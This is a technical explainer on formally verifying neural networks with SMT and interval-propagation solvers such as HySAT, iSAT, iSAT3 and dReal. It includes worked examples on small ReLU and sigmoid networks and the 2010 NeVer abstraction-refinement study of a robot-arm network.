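# Verifying neural networks with SMT and bounded model-checking solvers: HySAT, iSAT, iSAT3 and their successors

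## Turning a question about a neural network into a formula

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a claim about it, such as "for every input in this range the output stays below 1", and tries to prove the claim or find an input that breaks it. Some verifiers are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which are general-purpose programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. HySAT, its successor iSAT and the later iSAT3 are SMT solvers that accept constraints with nonlinear functions such as the exponential, which is why researchers have tried them on networks whose neurons compute such functions.

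Before any such solver can start, someone has to write both the network and the claim as a formula.

### The network as a function

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of neurons in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer before it by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases, which are fixed afterwards, so the trained network is a function o = F(i) from an input vector i to an output vector o.

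The two activation functions that matter here are the rectified linear unit (ReLU) and the sigmoid. ReLU(x) = max(0, x) has two straight pieces, returning 0 for negative sums and leaving positive sums unchanged. The sigmoid, sig(x) = 1/(1+e^-x), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and has no straight piece. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) compute by hand the output of a toy network that contains both. On the input (1, 2, 1), its two ReLU neurons receive the sums −1 and 1 and return 0 and 1. The sigmoid neuron then receives 0 − 1 = −1, and the output is 4·sig(−1), or about 1.08.

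Running a network like this on one input is easy. The difficulty lies in reasoning about all inputs at once.

### A property and its negation

A property links a condition Φ on the inputs to a condition Ψ on the outputs. Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, write it as an implication that must hold for all i and o:

(o = F(i) and Φ(i)) implies Ψ(o)

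*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives an example from an aircraft collision-avoidance network. Φ requires the intruding aircraft to be slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the network's own aircraft to be fast. The network picks the action with the lowest score, and Ψ requires the score for "do nothing" to be below 1,500. A proof covers exactly what Φ and Ψ express, and Albarghouthi, like others, thinks writing good properties is harder than proving them.

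An SMT solver cannot take the implication as it stands. The implication is a claim about every input, whereas the solver searches for one assignment of values that satisfies its constraints. Negation turns the first problem into the second. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side false, so the property fails exactly when some i and o satisfy

o = F(i) and Φ(i) and not Ψ(o)

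This formula goes to the solver. If the solver returns *sat*, the solution it found contains a counterexample, an input that meets Φ but whose output breaks Ψ. If it returns *unsat*, no such input exists, and the property is proved. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard query language for network verifiers, in which a query is satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true. The output conditions in a benchmark file therefore normally describe the outputs that violate the property.

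### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output y. The first hidden neuron has weights 1 and −1 and no bias. The second has weights 1 and 1 and bias −1. The output adds the two hidden values. With a1 and a2 for the sums before activation and h1 and h2 for the values after it, the constraints are:

```
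0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1        0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
a1 = x1 − x2
a2 = x1 + x2 − 1
(a1 > 0 implies h1 = a1) and (a1 ≤ 0 implies h1 = 0)
(a2 > 0 implies h2 = a2) and (a2 ≤ 0 implies h2 = 0)
y = h1 + h2
```

The fourth and fifth lines are Albarghouthi's encoding of ReLU, which captures the function exactly. The formula's length grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and connections.

Consider first the property y ≤ 1. The solver receives the constraints above together with the negation, y > 1. Each ReLU neuron is either active (positive sum) or inactive, which leaves four cases, and within each case the output is a plain linear expression:

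| Active neurons | Output y | What y > 1 would require |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2·x1 − 1 | x1 > 1 |
| first only | x1 − x2 | x1 > 1 + x2 |
| second only | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 > 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 > 1 |

Each of the four requirements contradicts the input bounds or arithmetic, so the answer is unsat. This means y ≤ 1 holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

Tightening the property to y ≤ 0.9 changes the solver's constraint to y > 0.9. The first case now has a solution, since x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5 give h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0.5 and y = 1, so the solver returns sat. Running the network once on that input confirms the result, but no single run can confirm an unsat result.

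Testing could easily have missed this failure. If we divide the square of possible inputs into a hundred equal cells and test the network at the centre of each, the largest output is exactly 0.9 and all hundred tests pass, although the property fails on about 5 percent of the square. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) makes the general point that a test checks one input vector and leaves the rest of the admissible set unchecked.

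### How a solver searches

Listing the cases works for two neurons, but 300 ReLU neurons have 2^300 combinations of active and inactive, a 91-digit number. A solver therefore has to rule out most combinations without checking them one by one, using techniques from SAT solving.

SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula over true/false variables can come out true. Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables or negated variables, and every clause must hold. Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, describe as a loop:

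1. Decide: pick a variable without a value and guess one.
2. Propagate: wherever a clause has only one way left to be true, set that variable accordingly, and repeat.
3. If some variable would have to be both true and false, trace the conflict back to its causes, add a new clause that excludes them, and undo decisions until the new clause can hold.
4. Stop with sat when every variable has a value and no conflict remains, or with unsat when a conflict remains that no change of decisions can remove.

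Suppose a solver is given the clauses (not p or q), (not p or not q) and (p or r), and guesses that p is true. The first clause then forces q to be true and the second forces it to be false. Combining these two clauses removes q and leaves the new clause (not p). The solver withdraws its guess and sets p to false. The third clause then forces r to be true, which satisfies all three clauses, so the solver reports "sat". It keeps the learned clause (not p), which prevents the same conflict from occurring again (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2009, *Conflict-driven clause learning SAT solvers*).

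SAT is a textbook example of a problem that is hard in the worst case, but *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) reports that solving has improved in practice by orders of magnitude since a breakthrough around the year 2000. The number of cases alone therefore doesn't predict a verifier's running time.

A SAT solver can't handle arithmetic, so an SMT solver adds that ability. In the *lazy* design, the SMT solver replaces each arithmetic constraint with a true/false variable and uses the SAT solver to find an assignment that satisfies the resulting formula. It then passes the constraints chosen by that assignment to a theory solver, which handles only constraints joined by "and". For linear constraints, the theory solver can use the simplex algorithm from linear programming. If the constraints have a solution, the answer is sat. If not, the theory solver returns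 the constraints that conflict, and the SAT solver adds a clause that forbids this combination and resumes its search.

On the small network with y > 1, let P stand for a1 > 0 and Q for a2 > 0. Suppose the SAT search first makes both true. The theory solver finds that x1 would have to exceed 1, so the search learns (not P or not Q). With P still true, Q must now be false. The theory solver rejects that too, so the search learns (not P or Q), and the two clauses together imply (not P). With P false, the search tries Q true and then Q false, and the theory solver rejects both. No assignment remains, so the result is unsat.

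Here the solver visited all four cases, so learning did not shorten the search. Learning helps in larger networks, when a conflict involves only a few of the neurons. A single clause over two of 300 neurons rules out a quarter of all 2^300 combinations. Solvers built for neural networks add ways to delay splitting neurons into active and inactive cases. The HySAT family departs from the lazy design by narrowing intervals of values within the search.

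### Sound, complete, and the price of the sigmoid

A verifier is *sound* if whatever it proves is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. Isac and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition of soundness, which also requires sat answers to be correct.

The small network shows how a verifier can be sound but incomplete. Suppose a verifier bounds each neuron separately. It computes that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it does not prove y ≤ 1, because it ignores the fact that h1 and h2 cannot both be 1 on the same input. The verifier therefore has to return "don't know" for a true property. *FAME* (2026) characterises methods that rely on loose bounds in this way. Such methods are usually much faster than an exact search.

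For ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs, sound and complete algorithms can in principle answer every question, but the problem is NP-complete, so all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. For networks with sigmoid and related activations, Isac and colleagues proved that an algorithm able to answer every question exists if and only if one exists for the arithmetic of real numbers with the exponential function, a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Albarghouthi's textbook calls arithmetic with functions such as exp and cos undecidable, which is correct when sine or cosine is included. For the exponential alone, the question was still open in March 2026. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, had to assume Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials in number theory, to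 derive that an algorithm exists.

One practical way around the obstacle is to let every constraint be off by a small fixed amount, which makes the problem decidable. *Verisig* (2018), a method for systems with neural controllers, relies on this. iSAT allows a similar imprecision in its answers. Besides unsat and a definite solution, it can return what Grundt and colleagues call a candidate solution, an interval for each variable within which a solution might lie. An unsat answer is still a proof, but someone has to check whether a candidate solution contains a real counterexample.

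### Three kinds of property

The experiments with these solvers concern three kinds of property, and results for one say little about the difficulty of another.

The worked example checks an *output range over the whole input domain*. Φ allows every input the network can receive, and Ψ restricts the output to an interval. Leofante and colleagues credit Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella with the first automated verification of a neural network, in 2010, and the pair checked a property of this kind. Such properties are hard to verify because most neurons can take most of their possible values somewhere in the domain.

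*Local robustness* requires every input within a set distance ε of a sample of class c to get class c too. In an image classifier, Φ might allow each pixel value to change by at most 0.1. The negated Ψ is true when some other class scores at least as high as c. With ten classes, it is an "or" of nine comparisons.

Restricting the inputs to a small neighbourhood can greatly simplify the formula. The toy network can serve as a classifier that raises an alarm when y exceeds 0.5. At the input (0.8, 0.3), y = 0.6, so it raises the alarm. If each input may move by up to 0.04, both hidden neurons stay active and the case split disappears. Then y = 2·x1 − 1 never drops below 0.52, so the alarm is robust. If each input may move by up to 0.06, the alarm is not robust, because x1 = 0.74 and x2 = 0.3 give y = 0.48. The easier proof covers only the small square around one input, so robustness around another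 input needs a separate proof.

*Reachability of a bad state over time* arises when the network steers something. A robot's controller repeatedly reads the current state and picks an action, which changes the state. Even if the network provably never chooses "right" when there is an obstacle on the right, the robot may still hit a wall, for instance because it arrives too fast to stop. To rule that out, the formula has to describe the robot's motion as well as the network, and the solver searches for a run of the whole system that starts in an allowed state and ends in a bad one. Bounded model checking does this for a fixed number of steps by copying the network and the motion into the formula once per step. Checking ten steps therefore takes ten copies of every neuron, and an unsat result does not rule out reaching a bad state at the eleventh step.

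The literature also uses "reachability" for a problem that doesn't involve time. Isac and colleagues use it to mean computing the largest and smallest output over a set of inputs, which is the same as the output-range problem.

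## How HySAT, iSAT and iSAT3 search with intervals

HySAT and its successors store an interval of possible values for every variable. The same search that sets true/false variables also shrinks these intervals, so the solvers don't need the lazy design's separate theory solver. Martin Fränzle, Christian Herde and three colleagues published this method, the iSAT algorithm, in the 2007 paper *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure*.

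### Breaking the formula into single operations

Before the search starts, the solver breaks every arithmetic constraint into *simple bounds* and *primitive constraints*. A simple bound compares one variable with a constant, as in x ≤ 1. A primitive constraint contains a single operation, as in h = x + y or h = sin x. Auxiliary variables hold the intermediate results, so the constraint x + y·z < 7 turns into

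```
t1 = y · z
t2 = x + t1
t2 < 7
```

After this step the solver needs only one routine for each operation, called a *propagator* (the developers call it a "contractor" in their papers). Winterer, Seufert and colleagues note in *ICP and IC3 with Stronger Generalization* (2021) that supporting a new operation in iSAT3 requires only a new propagator. The drawback is a large number of variables, because every intermediate result in every neuron gets its own interval.

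### Narrowing in both directions

Interval constraint propagation removes values that no solution can have. *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example h = x + y, with h in [1, 9], x in [1, 3] and y in [4, 10].

1. Forwards, to h: the smallest possible sum is 1 + 4 = 5 and the largest is 3 + 10 = 13. Only the part of [5, 13] inside the old interval [1, 9] can hold a solution, so h shrinks to [5, 9].
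2. Backwards, to y: since y = h − x, it lies between 5 − 3 = 2 and 9 − 1 = 8. Together with the old bounds this gives [4, 8].
3. Backwards, to x: since x = h − y, it lies between 5 − 8 = −3 and 9 − 4 = 5. The old interval [1, 3] is already tighter, so x keeps it.

A second pass changes nothing. If the old and new intervals for a variable have no value in common, the current box of values contains no solution, and the solver has found a conflict. For instance, h = 3, x in [0, 1] and y in [−1, 1] conflict because the sum can't exceed 2.

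In a longer formula, narrowing one variable may allow the solver to narrow others, so it keeps a queue of changed variables and revisits every primitive constraint that contains one. The order of the queue affects the amount of work. For example, if x changes in the constraints h1 = x + h2 and h2 = x², a solver that handles the sum first has to compute h1 again after it uses the square to narrow h2. Scheibler and colleagues found hundreds of constraints with this structure in a single formula for a network and the machine it controlled.

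### One sigmoid neuron

The three solvers share an input language. A sigmoid neuron with one input x between 0 and 1, weight 4 and bias −2 looks like this in it, together with the demand that the output be at least 0.8:

```
DECL
  real [0, 1] x;
  real [-2, 2] a;
  real [0, 1] y;
EXPR
  a = 4*x - 2;
  y * (1 + exp(-a)) = 1;
  y >= 0.8;
```

The sigmoid appears multiplied out because the language's ordinary operators include exp but not division. The table gives the intervals, rounded to three decimals. The middle column runs from the input down to the output, and the right-hand column from the output back up to the input.

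| Quantity | Forwards from x in [0, 1] | Backwards from y ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| x | [0, 1] | [0.847, 1] |
| a = 4x − 2 | [−2, 2] | [1.386, 2] |
| e^−a | [0.135, 7.389] | [0.135, 0.25] |
| 1 + e^−a | [1.135, 8.389] | [1.135, 1.25] |
| y | [0.119, 0.881] | [0.8, 0.881] |

The solver has discarded almost 85 percent of the inputs without making a guess. If the formula had required y ≥ 0.9, the forward pass alone would have produced a conflict, because y never exceeds 0.881, and the solver would have returned unsat.

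The computed ranges are exact in this case because every quantity appears once in the chain and every step only rises or only falls. Scheibler and colleagues found the backward direction very hard in a full network, where exponentials are nested. Grundt and colleagues later tried a dedicated sigmoid propagator that handles the whole chain in one step.

### A ReLU network without case splits

The interval approach can save work on the two-neuron ReLU network from the previous section, where the lazy solver went through all four combinations of active and inactive neurons. The network's inputs x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, its hidden values are h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and its output is y = h1 + h2.

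To check the property y ≤ 1.2, the solver looks for y > 1.2. Each hidden value is at most 1, so the other must exceed 0.2. Both neurons are therefore active, and no case split is needed. For the inputs, x1 − x2 > 0.2 gives x2 < 0.8, and x1 + x2 − 1 > 0.2 gives x2 > 0.2. With x2 between 0.2 and 0.8, both hidden values are below 0.8, so each must exceed 0.4, which narrows x2 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Both hidden values are then below 0.6, so each must also exceed 0.6, which is a conflict. The solver has made no decision that it could undo, so the answer is unsat.

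iSAT's developers at the University of Freiburg describe this direct control of arithmetic as the main difference from lazy solvers. It lets the solver also apply clause learning, backtracking and restarts, the techniques behind the progress of SAT solving, to nonlinear arithmetic.

### Deciding and learning

Narrowing often stalls before it reaches a conflict or a solution. The solver then makes a decision by splitting a variable's interval, often at the midpoint, and setting one part aside. In *iSAT3 Manual*, Scheibler (2016) uses the constraint x·y = 8 with x and y both in [2, 4]. At first no bound can move. If the solver decides x ≥ 3, propagation lowers the upper bound of y to 8/3, since any larger y would make the product exceed 8. Narrowing then stalls again, and the solver makes another decision.

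Adding a true/false variable b and two clauses to this example, (b or y ≥ 3) and (not b or x < 3), shows how learning works. After the decision x ≥ 3, y is at most 8/3, so y ≥ 3 is false and the first clause makes b true. The second clause makes b false. The solver traces this conflict back to a single cause, the bound x ≥ 3. It learns the clause x < 3 and never returns to the half where x ≥ 3.

Most conflicts have several causes. If the bounds x ≥ 3 and z ≤ 1 together cause a conflict, the solver learns the clause (x < 3 or z > 1). This clause removes the region with x ≥ 3 and z ≤ 1 from the search, whatever values the other variables take.

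iSAT3 reaches this point by turning bounds into literals, which are true/false variables or their negations. One literal can stand for x ≥ 5 and the negation of another for x ≤ 7, and setting both restricts x to [5, 7]. Winterer and colleagues describe how the propagators write their deductions as clauses over such literals. For x1 = x2 + x3, one clause might be "x2 ≥ 5 and x3 ≥ 1 imply x1 ≥ 6". The solver creates these clauses only when the search needs them, since it could never list all possible bounds in advance.

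### Two rules that make the search stop

Over the real numbers, propagation can keep narrowing intervals forever. For example, the constraints y = x and x = y/2, with both variables in [0, 1], have only the solution x = y = 0. Propagation lowers the upper bound to 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and in exact arithmetic never reaches 0.

The *minimum progress* rule ends such sequences. The solver discards a new bound if it improves on the old one by no more than a set amount, unless the new bound produces a conflict. With a minimum progress of 0.01, the sequence above stops at 1/64, because the next step would gain less than 0.008. Under the second rule, the solver only splits intervals wider than the *minimal splitting width*. Users choose both values on the command line.

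Discarding a bound can't lead to a false proof, because the solver keeps a larger interval than it had to. But it can slow the search. Scheibler and colleagues point out that coarser intervals lead to extra conflicts and decisions later, while a smaller minimum progress can create millions of literals.

### Unsat, sat and candidate solution

The two rules guarantee an end to the search but not a definite result, so iSAT3 has three possible answers.

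An *unsat* result is a proof that the solver has ruled out the entire search space. Computers store the ends of intervals as floating-point numbers with limited precision, so careless rounding could invalidate the proof. For example, a solver that keeps two decimals might have to solve 3·x = 1. If it rounds 1/3 to the nearest value, x gets the interval [0.33, 0.33], the product is 0.99, and the solver reports a conflict although a solution exists. The iSAT solvers round outward, moving lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The interval becomes [0.33, 0.34] and the product lies in [0.99, 1.02], which contains 1, so the solver keeps the solution x = 1/3. Outward rounding makes intervals slightly wider at every operation, and this adds up over long calculations.

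Outward rounding doesn't protect against programming errors, so Scheibler's manual limits its guarantee. *Proof Certificates and Non-linear Arithmetic Constraints* (Kupferschmid, Becker and colleagues, 2011) extends iSAT to record a proof for each unsat answer and presents a separate program that checks the proof.

When iSAT3 answers *sat*, it reports an interval for each variable, and any values chosen from those intervals satisfy the formula. For a² + b² = c² over whole numbers from 1 to 100, it returns the single values 3, 4 and 5. Sigmoid networks rarely give such an exact result, because an equation like y = e^x can't hold at every point of a box that has some width in each direction, and a computer can hardly ever store e^x exactly.

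The solver returns *candidate solution* in the remaining cases, when it has reached a small box in which it finds no conflict and cannot go further under either stopping rule. Each primitive constraint on its own has a solution somewhere in the box, but there may be no point that satisfies all of them together. Scheibler says that most of these boxes contain a solution or lie close to one, and recommends that a user in doubt run the solver again with smaller settings.

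Scheibler and colleagues attribute this third answer to the undecidability of the logic that iSAT supports, which includes sine and cosine. No algorithm can decide every formula in an undecidable logic, so a solver that never gives a wrong answer must either run forever on some formulas or stop without deciding them. The stopping rules make it stop. The interval search also leaves some formulas undecided when they contain the exponential function but not sine or cosine, although it is still unknown whether that logic is decidable.

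With neural networks, checking a candidate solution often only requires running the network on input values from the box. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is real. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because another point in the box might still violate the property.

The small ReLU network shows how a solver can return a candidate solution even when the property is true. The previous section proved y ≤ 1 by cases. A solver that relies on intervals alone looks for y > 1 and again finds that both neurons must be active, but it cannot rule out that case. Suppose repeated splitting has confined x2 to an interval [l, l + w]. The first hidden value can be as large as 1 − l and the second as large as l + w. These upper bounds sum to 1 + w, which exceeds 1 however small w is. The search ends with a tiny box near x1 = 1, although no point in it gives an output above 1.

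### Lost dependencies between variables

In the last example, the first hidden value is largest when x2 = l and the second is largest when x2 = l + w, so no single input maximizes both. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable, which is known as the *dependency problem*. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates the problem with x − x. For x in [0, 1], interval subtraction gives [−1, 1], although the result is always 0.

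Layered networks are prone to this error because all neurons in a layer depend on the same values from the layer before, and the next layer combines their outputs. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) gives the example of a network with inputs x in [1, 3] and y in [2, 4] and hidden values 2x + y and x + 2y. Computing intervals layer by layer puts the output in [−5, 7], the result of subtracting [4, 10] from [5, 11]. But the second hidden value minus the first is y − x, which stays between −1 and 3, so the computed interval is three times as wide as the true one.

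The overestimate can grow with each layer. Suppose a network has no activation functions, one layer computes u = x + y and v = x − y, and the next computes (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2. Together the two layers return x and y unchanged. Yet if both inputs lie in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts u and v, and then the outputs, in [−2, 2]. Each repetition of the two layers doubles the width again, so after ten repetitions the computed interval is [−1024, 1024]. Intervals in a sigmoid network can't grow like this because every neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, but they can still fill that whole range, and then they carry no information about the inputs.

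Splitting intervals reduces this overestimation but multiplies the number of boxes to search. Cutting [0, 1] into n equal pieces narrows the result for x − x to [−1/n, 1/n] on each piece. A network with five inputs, each cut into ten pieces, has 100,000 boxes. A solver that learns from conflicts doesn't have to visit all of them, but a wide input range combined with many inputs remains the hardest case for it.

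Another remedy is to carry formulas in the input variables through the network instead of numbers, so that shared terms in 2x + y and x + 2y cancel. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) combines this idea with splitting, and specialised verifiers build on it. In 2011 the iSAT developers Althaus, Becker and colleagues instead connected iSAT to a linear programming solver, which treats linear constraints jointly, because intervals alone perform poorly on them. This would settle whether y ≤ 1 holds in the small network once both neurons are known to be active.

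### The same compromise in dReal

dReal is another SMT solver that searches with intervals and accepts exponentials. Its answers are *unsat* and *δ-sat*, where δ (delta) is a positive tolerance that the user sets. The theory comes from Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. They rewrite each constraint as an equation f(x) = 0 and define its δ-weakening as |f(x)| ≤ δ. Unsat still refers to the original formula, whereas δ-sat means that the weakened one has a solution. Some formulas have no solution until one weakens them, and for these the solver may correctly give either answer.

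This overlap makes the problem decidable as long as every variable has a bounded range. Gao and colleagues prove this by showing that, on bounded ranges, one can compute a finite grid so fine that no function in the formula changes by more than δ/4 between neighbouring points. Evaluating the formula approximately at each grid point is then enough to choose a correct answer. They also show that the relaxed problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions. Verifying sigmoid networks with a small tolerance is therefore in the same complexity class as exact ReLU verification.

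A δ-sat answer guarantees more than a candidate solution does, because it means that a single point satisfies all constraints at once, each to within δ. In iSAT, the user sets the width of the boxes, not the error in the constraints. How badly a point in the box violates a constraint depends on how steep the functions are. For example, a weight of 1,000 turns a difference of 0.001 in the input into a difference of 1 in the sum.

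Gao and colleagues argue that δ-sat is useful even when it doesn't correspond to a real solution, because a system that becomes unsafe after a tiny change is hardly safe in practice. The small network's property y ≤ 1 is an example, since the output reaches exactly 1 and any increase would violate the property. But this argument is about engineering margins, and a δ-sat answer doesn't prove the exact claim y ≤ 1, however small δ is.

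The two solvers also differ in architecture. Gao and colleagues analyse a framework that uses interval propagation as a theory solver within the usual SMT scheme, whereas iSAT merges the Boolean and interval searches. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) states that dReal produces logical proofs of its answers, which a separate theorem prover can check.

### From HySAT to iSAT3

Two different solvers are named HySAT. The first, which Fränzle and Herde described in 2006, relied on linear programming and therefore on linear constraints. The second, from 2007 and 2008, runs the iSAT algorithm and accepts exponentials, sines and other nonlinear functions, so only the second can take a sigmoid network as it is. The University of Oldenburg warns readers on its *HySAT* page not to mix up the two.

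| Solver | Described in | Search | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First HySAT | 2006 | linear programming | replaced by the second HySAT |
| Second HySAT | 2007–08 | interval propagation; every decision splits an interval | bug fixes only; last Linux version dates from 2009 |
| iSAT | 2008 | as in the second HySAT | replaced by iSAT3; version 1.0 still on offer |
| iSAT3 | 2013 | interval propagation over literals; decides existing literals first | versions up to 0.04; part of a commercial product |

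iSAT3 is a new implementation and not an extension of the iSAT program. The cores of HySAT and iSAT work on the bounds themselves, and each of their decisions splits an interval. The core of iSAT3 works on literals, as a SAT solver does, and it first decides literals that already exist before it splits any interval. For a ReLU network this means that iSAT3 can begin with a question such as whether a neuron's sum is positive, which settles that neuron's case at once. A sigmoid neuron has no such cases, so there the search soon comes down to splitting intervals in all three programs. Scheibler, Kupferschmid and Becker (2013) reported a typical speedup of one to two orders of magnitude for their improvements to iSAT.

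The solvers share two modes, one for single formulas and one for bounded model checking. In a file for a single formula, the DECL section declares the variables and their ranges, and the EXPR section contains the constraints, as in the neuron above. Every range must have a lower and an upper limit, and Scheibler advises making it as small as possible. For bounded model checking, three sections replace EXPR. INIT describes the starting states, TRANS describes one step, and TARGET describes the states to look for. In TRANS, x' is the value of x after the step.

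Scheibler's example starts with x = 0.5, alternately adds 2 to x and halves it, and has the target x > 3.5. iSAT3 builds and solves a separate formula for each number of steps, starting from zero. The values of x are 0.5, 2.5, 1.25, 3.25, 1.625 and 3.625, so iSAT3 returns unsat for zero to four steps and sat for five, then prints the whole run. To check a neural controller, the user writes both the network and the machine it controls into TRANS.

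The University of Freiburg offers iSAT3 for research and evaluation, and commercial users need written permission. By 2021 the solver was also part of BTC EmbeddedPlatform, a commercial test tool. Winterer and colleagues report that the tool uses it to find unreachable code in embedded software, such as the software in cars. This use has shaped the solver's later development. Since version 0.03 iSAT3 has been able to reason exactly about floating-point numbers, and its developers have added model-checking methods, including k-induction and IC3, that can prove that a bad state cannot be reached in any number of steps.

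## Abstraction and refinement: the robot-arm network verified with HySAT in 2010

In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa used HySAT to check a network that predicts the position of a robot arm. Their tool, which they describe further in *NeVer* (2011), gives HySAT a simplified network made of linear constraints. HySAT accepts exponentials, so it could have taken the network's exact formula, but *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) argues against this. Pulina and Tacchella consider arithmetic with such functions undecidable and expect even approximate reasoning about realistic networks to require too much computation.

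The simplified network is an *abstraction*: it allows every output the real network can produce and possibly more. A property proved for the abstraction therefore also holds for the real network, but a counterexample may depend on an output the real network cannot produce. If so, the counterexample is *spurious*, and NeVer builds a more precise abstraction and tries again.

### Boxes in place of the sigmoid

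The network has one hidden layer. If a_j is the sum that reaches hidden neuron j, the network's output is

F(x) = c1·sig(a1) + ... + cm·sig(am) + d

where the c's are output weights and d is a bias. Everything except the sigmoid is linear, so only the sigmoid needs simplifying.

The sigmoid is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4. Over any stretch of length p it therefore rises by at most p/4. The abstraction cuts the horizontal axis into pieces of length p and covers the curve above each piece with a box of height p/4. An abstract neuron with the sum a may return any value in its box:

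```
a ≤ x0         [0, p/4]                where sig(x0) = p/4
x0 < a < x1    [sig(k), sig(k) + p/4]  where k is a, rounded down to a multiple of p
a ≥ x1         [1 − p/4, 1]            where sig(x1) = 1 − p/4
```

If a neuron's sum is an interval, the output's lower limit comes from the box at the interval's left end and its upper limit from the box at the right end.

The goal is to prove that F(x) stays between two limits l and h for every allowed input x. Suppose HySAT has shown that the abstract network's output never leaves this range. For any input x, the real and abstract neurons compute the same sums, and each real value sig(a_j) lies in the box of the matching abstract neuron. Interval multiplication and addition keep every possible result, so the abstract network's output interval contains F(x). Since that interval lies between l and h, F(x) does too.

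The abstract network can fail even when the real one is safe, but the error is easy to calculate. For a single input, the abstract output is an interval of width p/4 times the sum of the absolute output weights. If the real output always stays at least that far from both limits, the abstract network is safe too. A small enough p therefore exists for every property that holds with a positive margin, but refinement may never end if the margin is zero.

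### One neuron at two values of p

The output of the sigmoid neuron from the previous section, y = sig(4x − 2) with x between 0 and 1, never exceeds 0.881, so the property y ≤ 0.95 is true.

With p = 0.5, each box is 0.125 high. The top box spans outputs from 0.875 to 1 and covers every sum a ≥ 1.946, where the sigmoid is at least 0.875. HySAT looks for an abstract output above 0.95 and finds one near the right end of the input range, such as with x in [0.99, 1]. NeVer then runs the real neuron on the midpoint, x = 0.995. The sum is 1.98 and the output is only 0.879, so the counterexample is spurious.

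With p = 0.25, the boxes are 0.0625 high and the top box starts at a = 2.708, above the neuron's largest sum, a = 2. That sum falls in a box that runs from 0.881 to 0.943, and the other boxes the neuron can reach end lower. No abstract output exceeds 0.95, so HySAT returns unsat and the property holds for the real neuron.

### Why "triggered" and not "guided"

NeVer automates these steps in a loop:

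1. Build the abstract network for the current p.
2. Ask HySAT for an input on which the abstract output leaves the range. If none exists, report "safe" and stop.
3. Otherwise take the midpoint of each input interval that HySAT returned and run the real network on it. If the real output leaves the range too, report "unsafe" and stop.
4. If it does not, divide p by a fixed rate r and start again.

Researchers had already used a similar loop, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), to verify hardware and software. In CEGAR, the spurious counterexample determines which part of the abstraction becomes more precise. In NeVer, every spurious counterexample leads to the same refinement, which shrinks every box of every neuron. Pulina and Tacchella therefore call their method counterexample-*triggered* abstraction refinement (CETAR).

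As a result, one refinement may leave the same counterexample in place. In the experiments, r is 1.1. For the neuron above, the first division lowers p from 0.5 to 0.455, but the abstract output at x = 0.995 still reaches 0.974. The second division lowers p to 0.413 and brings that output below 0.95.

Guided refinement is harder for sigmoids than for ReLUs. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes, a ReLU abstraction has a natural refinement, the split into active and inactive cases, which a sigmoid lacks. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) addresses this by picking a neuron whose value in the spurious counterexample does not fit the real curve and adding a two-segment linear bound that excludes that value. One such bound removes the counterexample and keeps the abstraction sound. The Genoa group also moved away from using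 a single p for the whole network. In *pyNeVer*, Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella give each neuron its own level of refinement.

### The robot arm

The case study concerns the PUMA 500, an industrial arm with six rotating joints. The network has three hidden neurons and predicts the position of the arm's tip along one axis from the six joint angles. Pulina and Tacchella trained it in 0.64 seconds on 141 examples from a simulator, all with positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range they considered safe for the arm.

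The network performed well by the usual statistical standard. In leave-one-out cross-validation, which leaves out each example in turn, trains on the rest and measures the error on the missing one, the root mean squared error was 0.024 metres and the largest single error was 0.123 metres. NeVer then checked whether the network could predict a position outside the safe range, and the limits were widened or narrowed according to the result. The first abstraction had p = 0.5.

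| Limits (metres) | Result | Rounds of the loop | HySAT time (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.01 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 2.10 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 5.66 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 4.99 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

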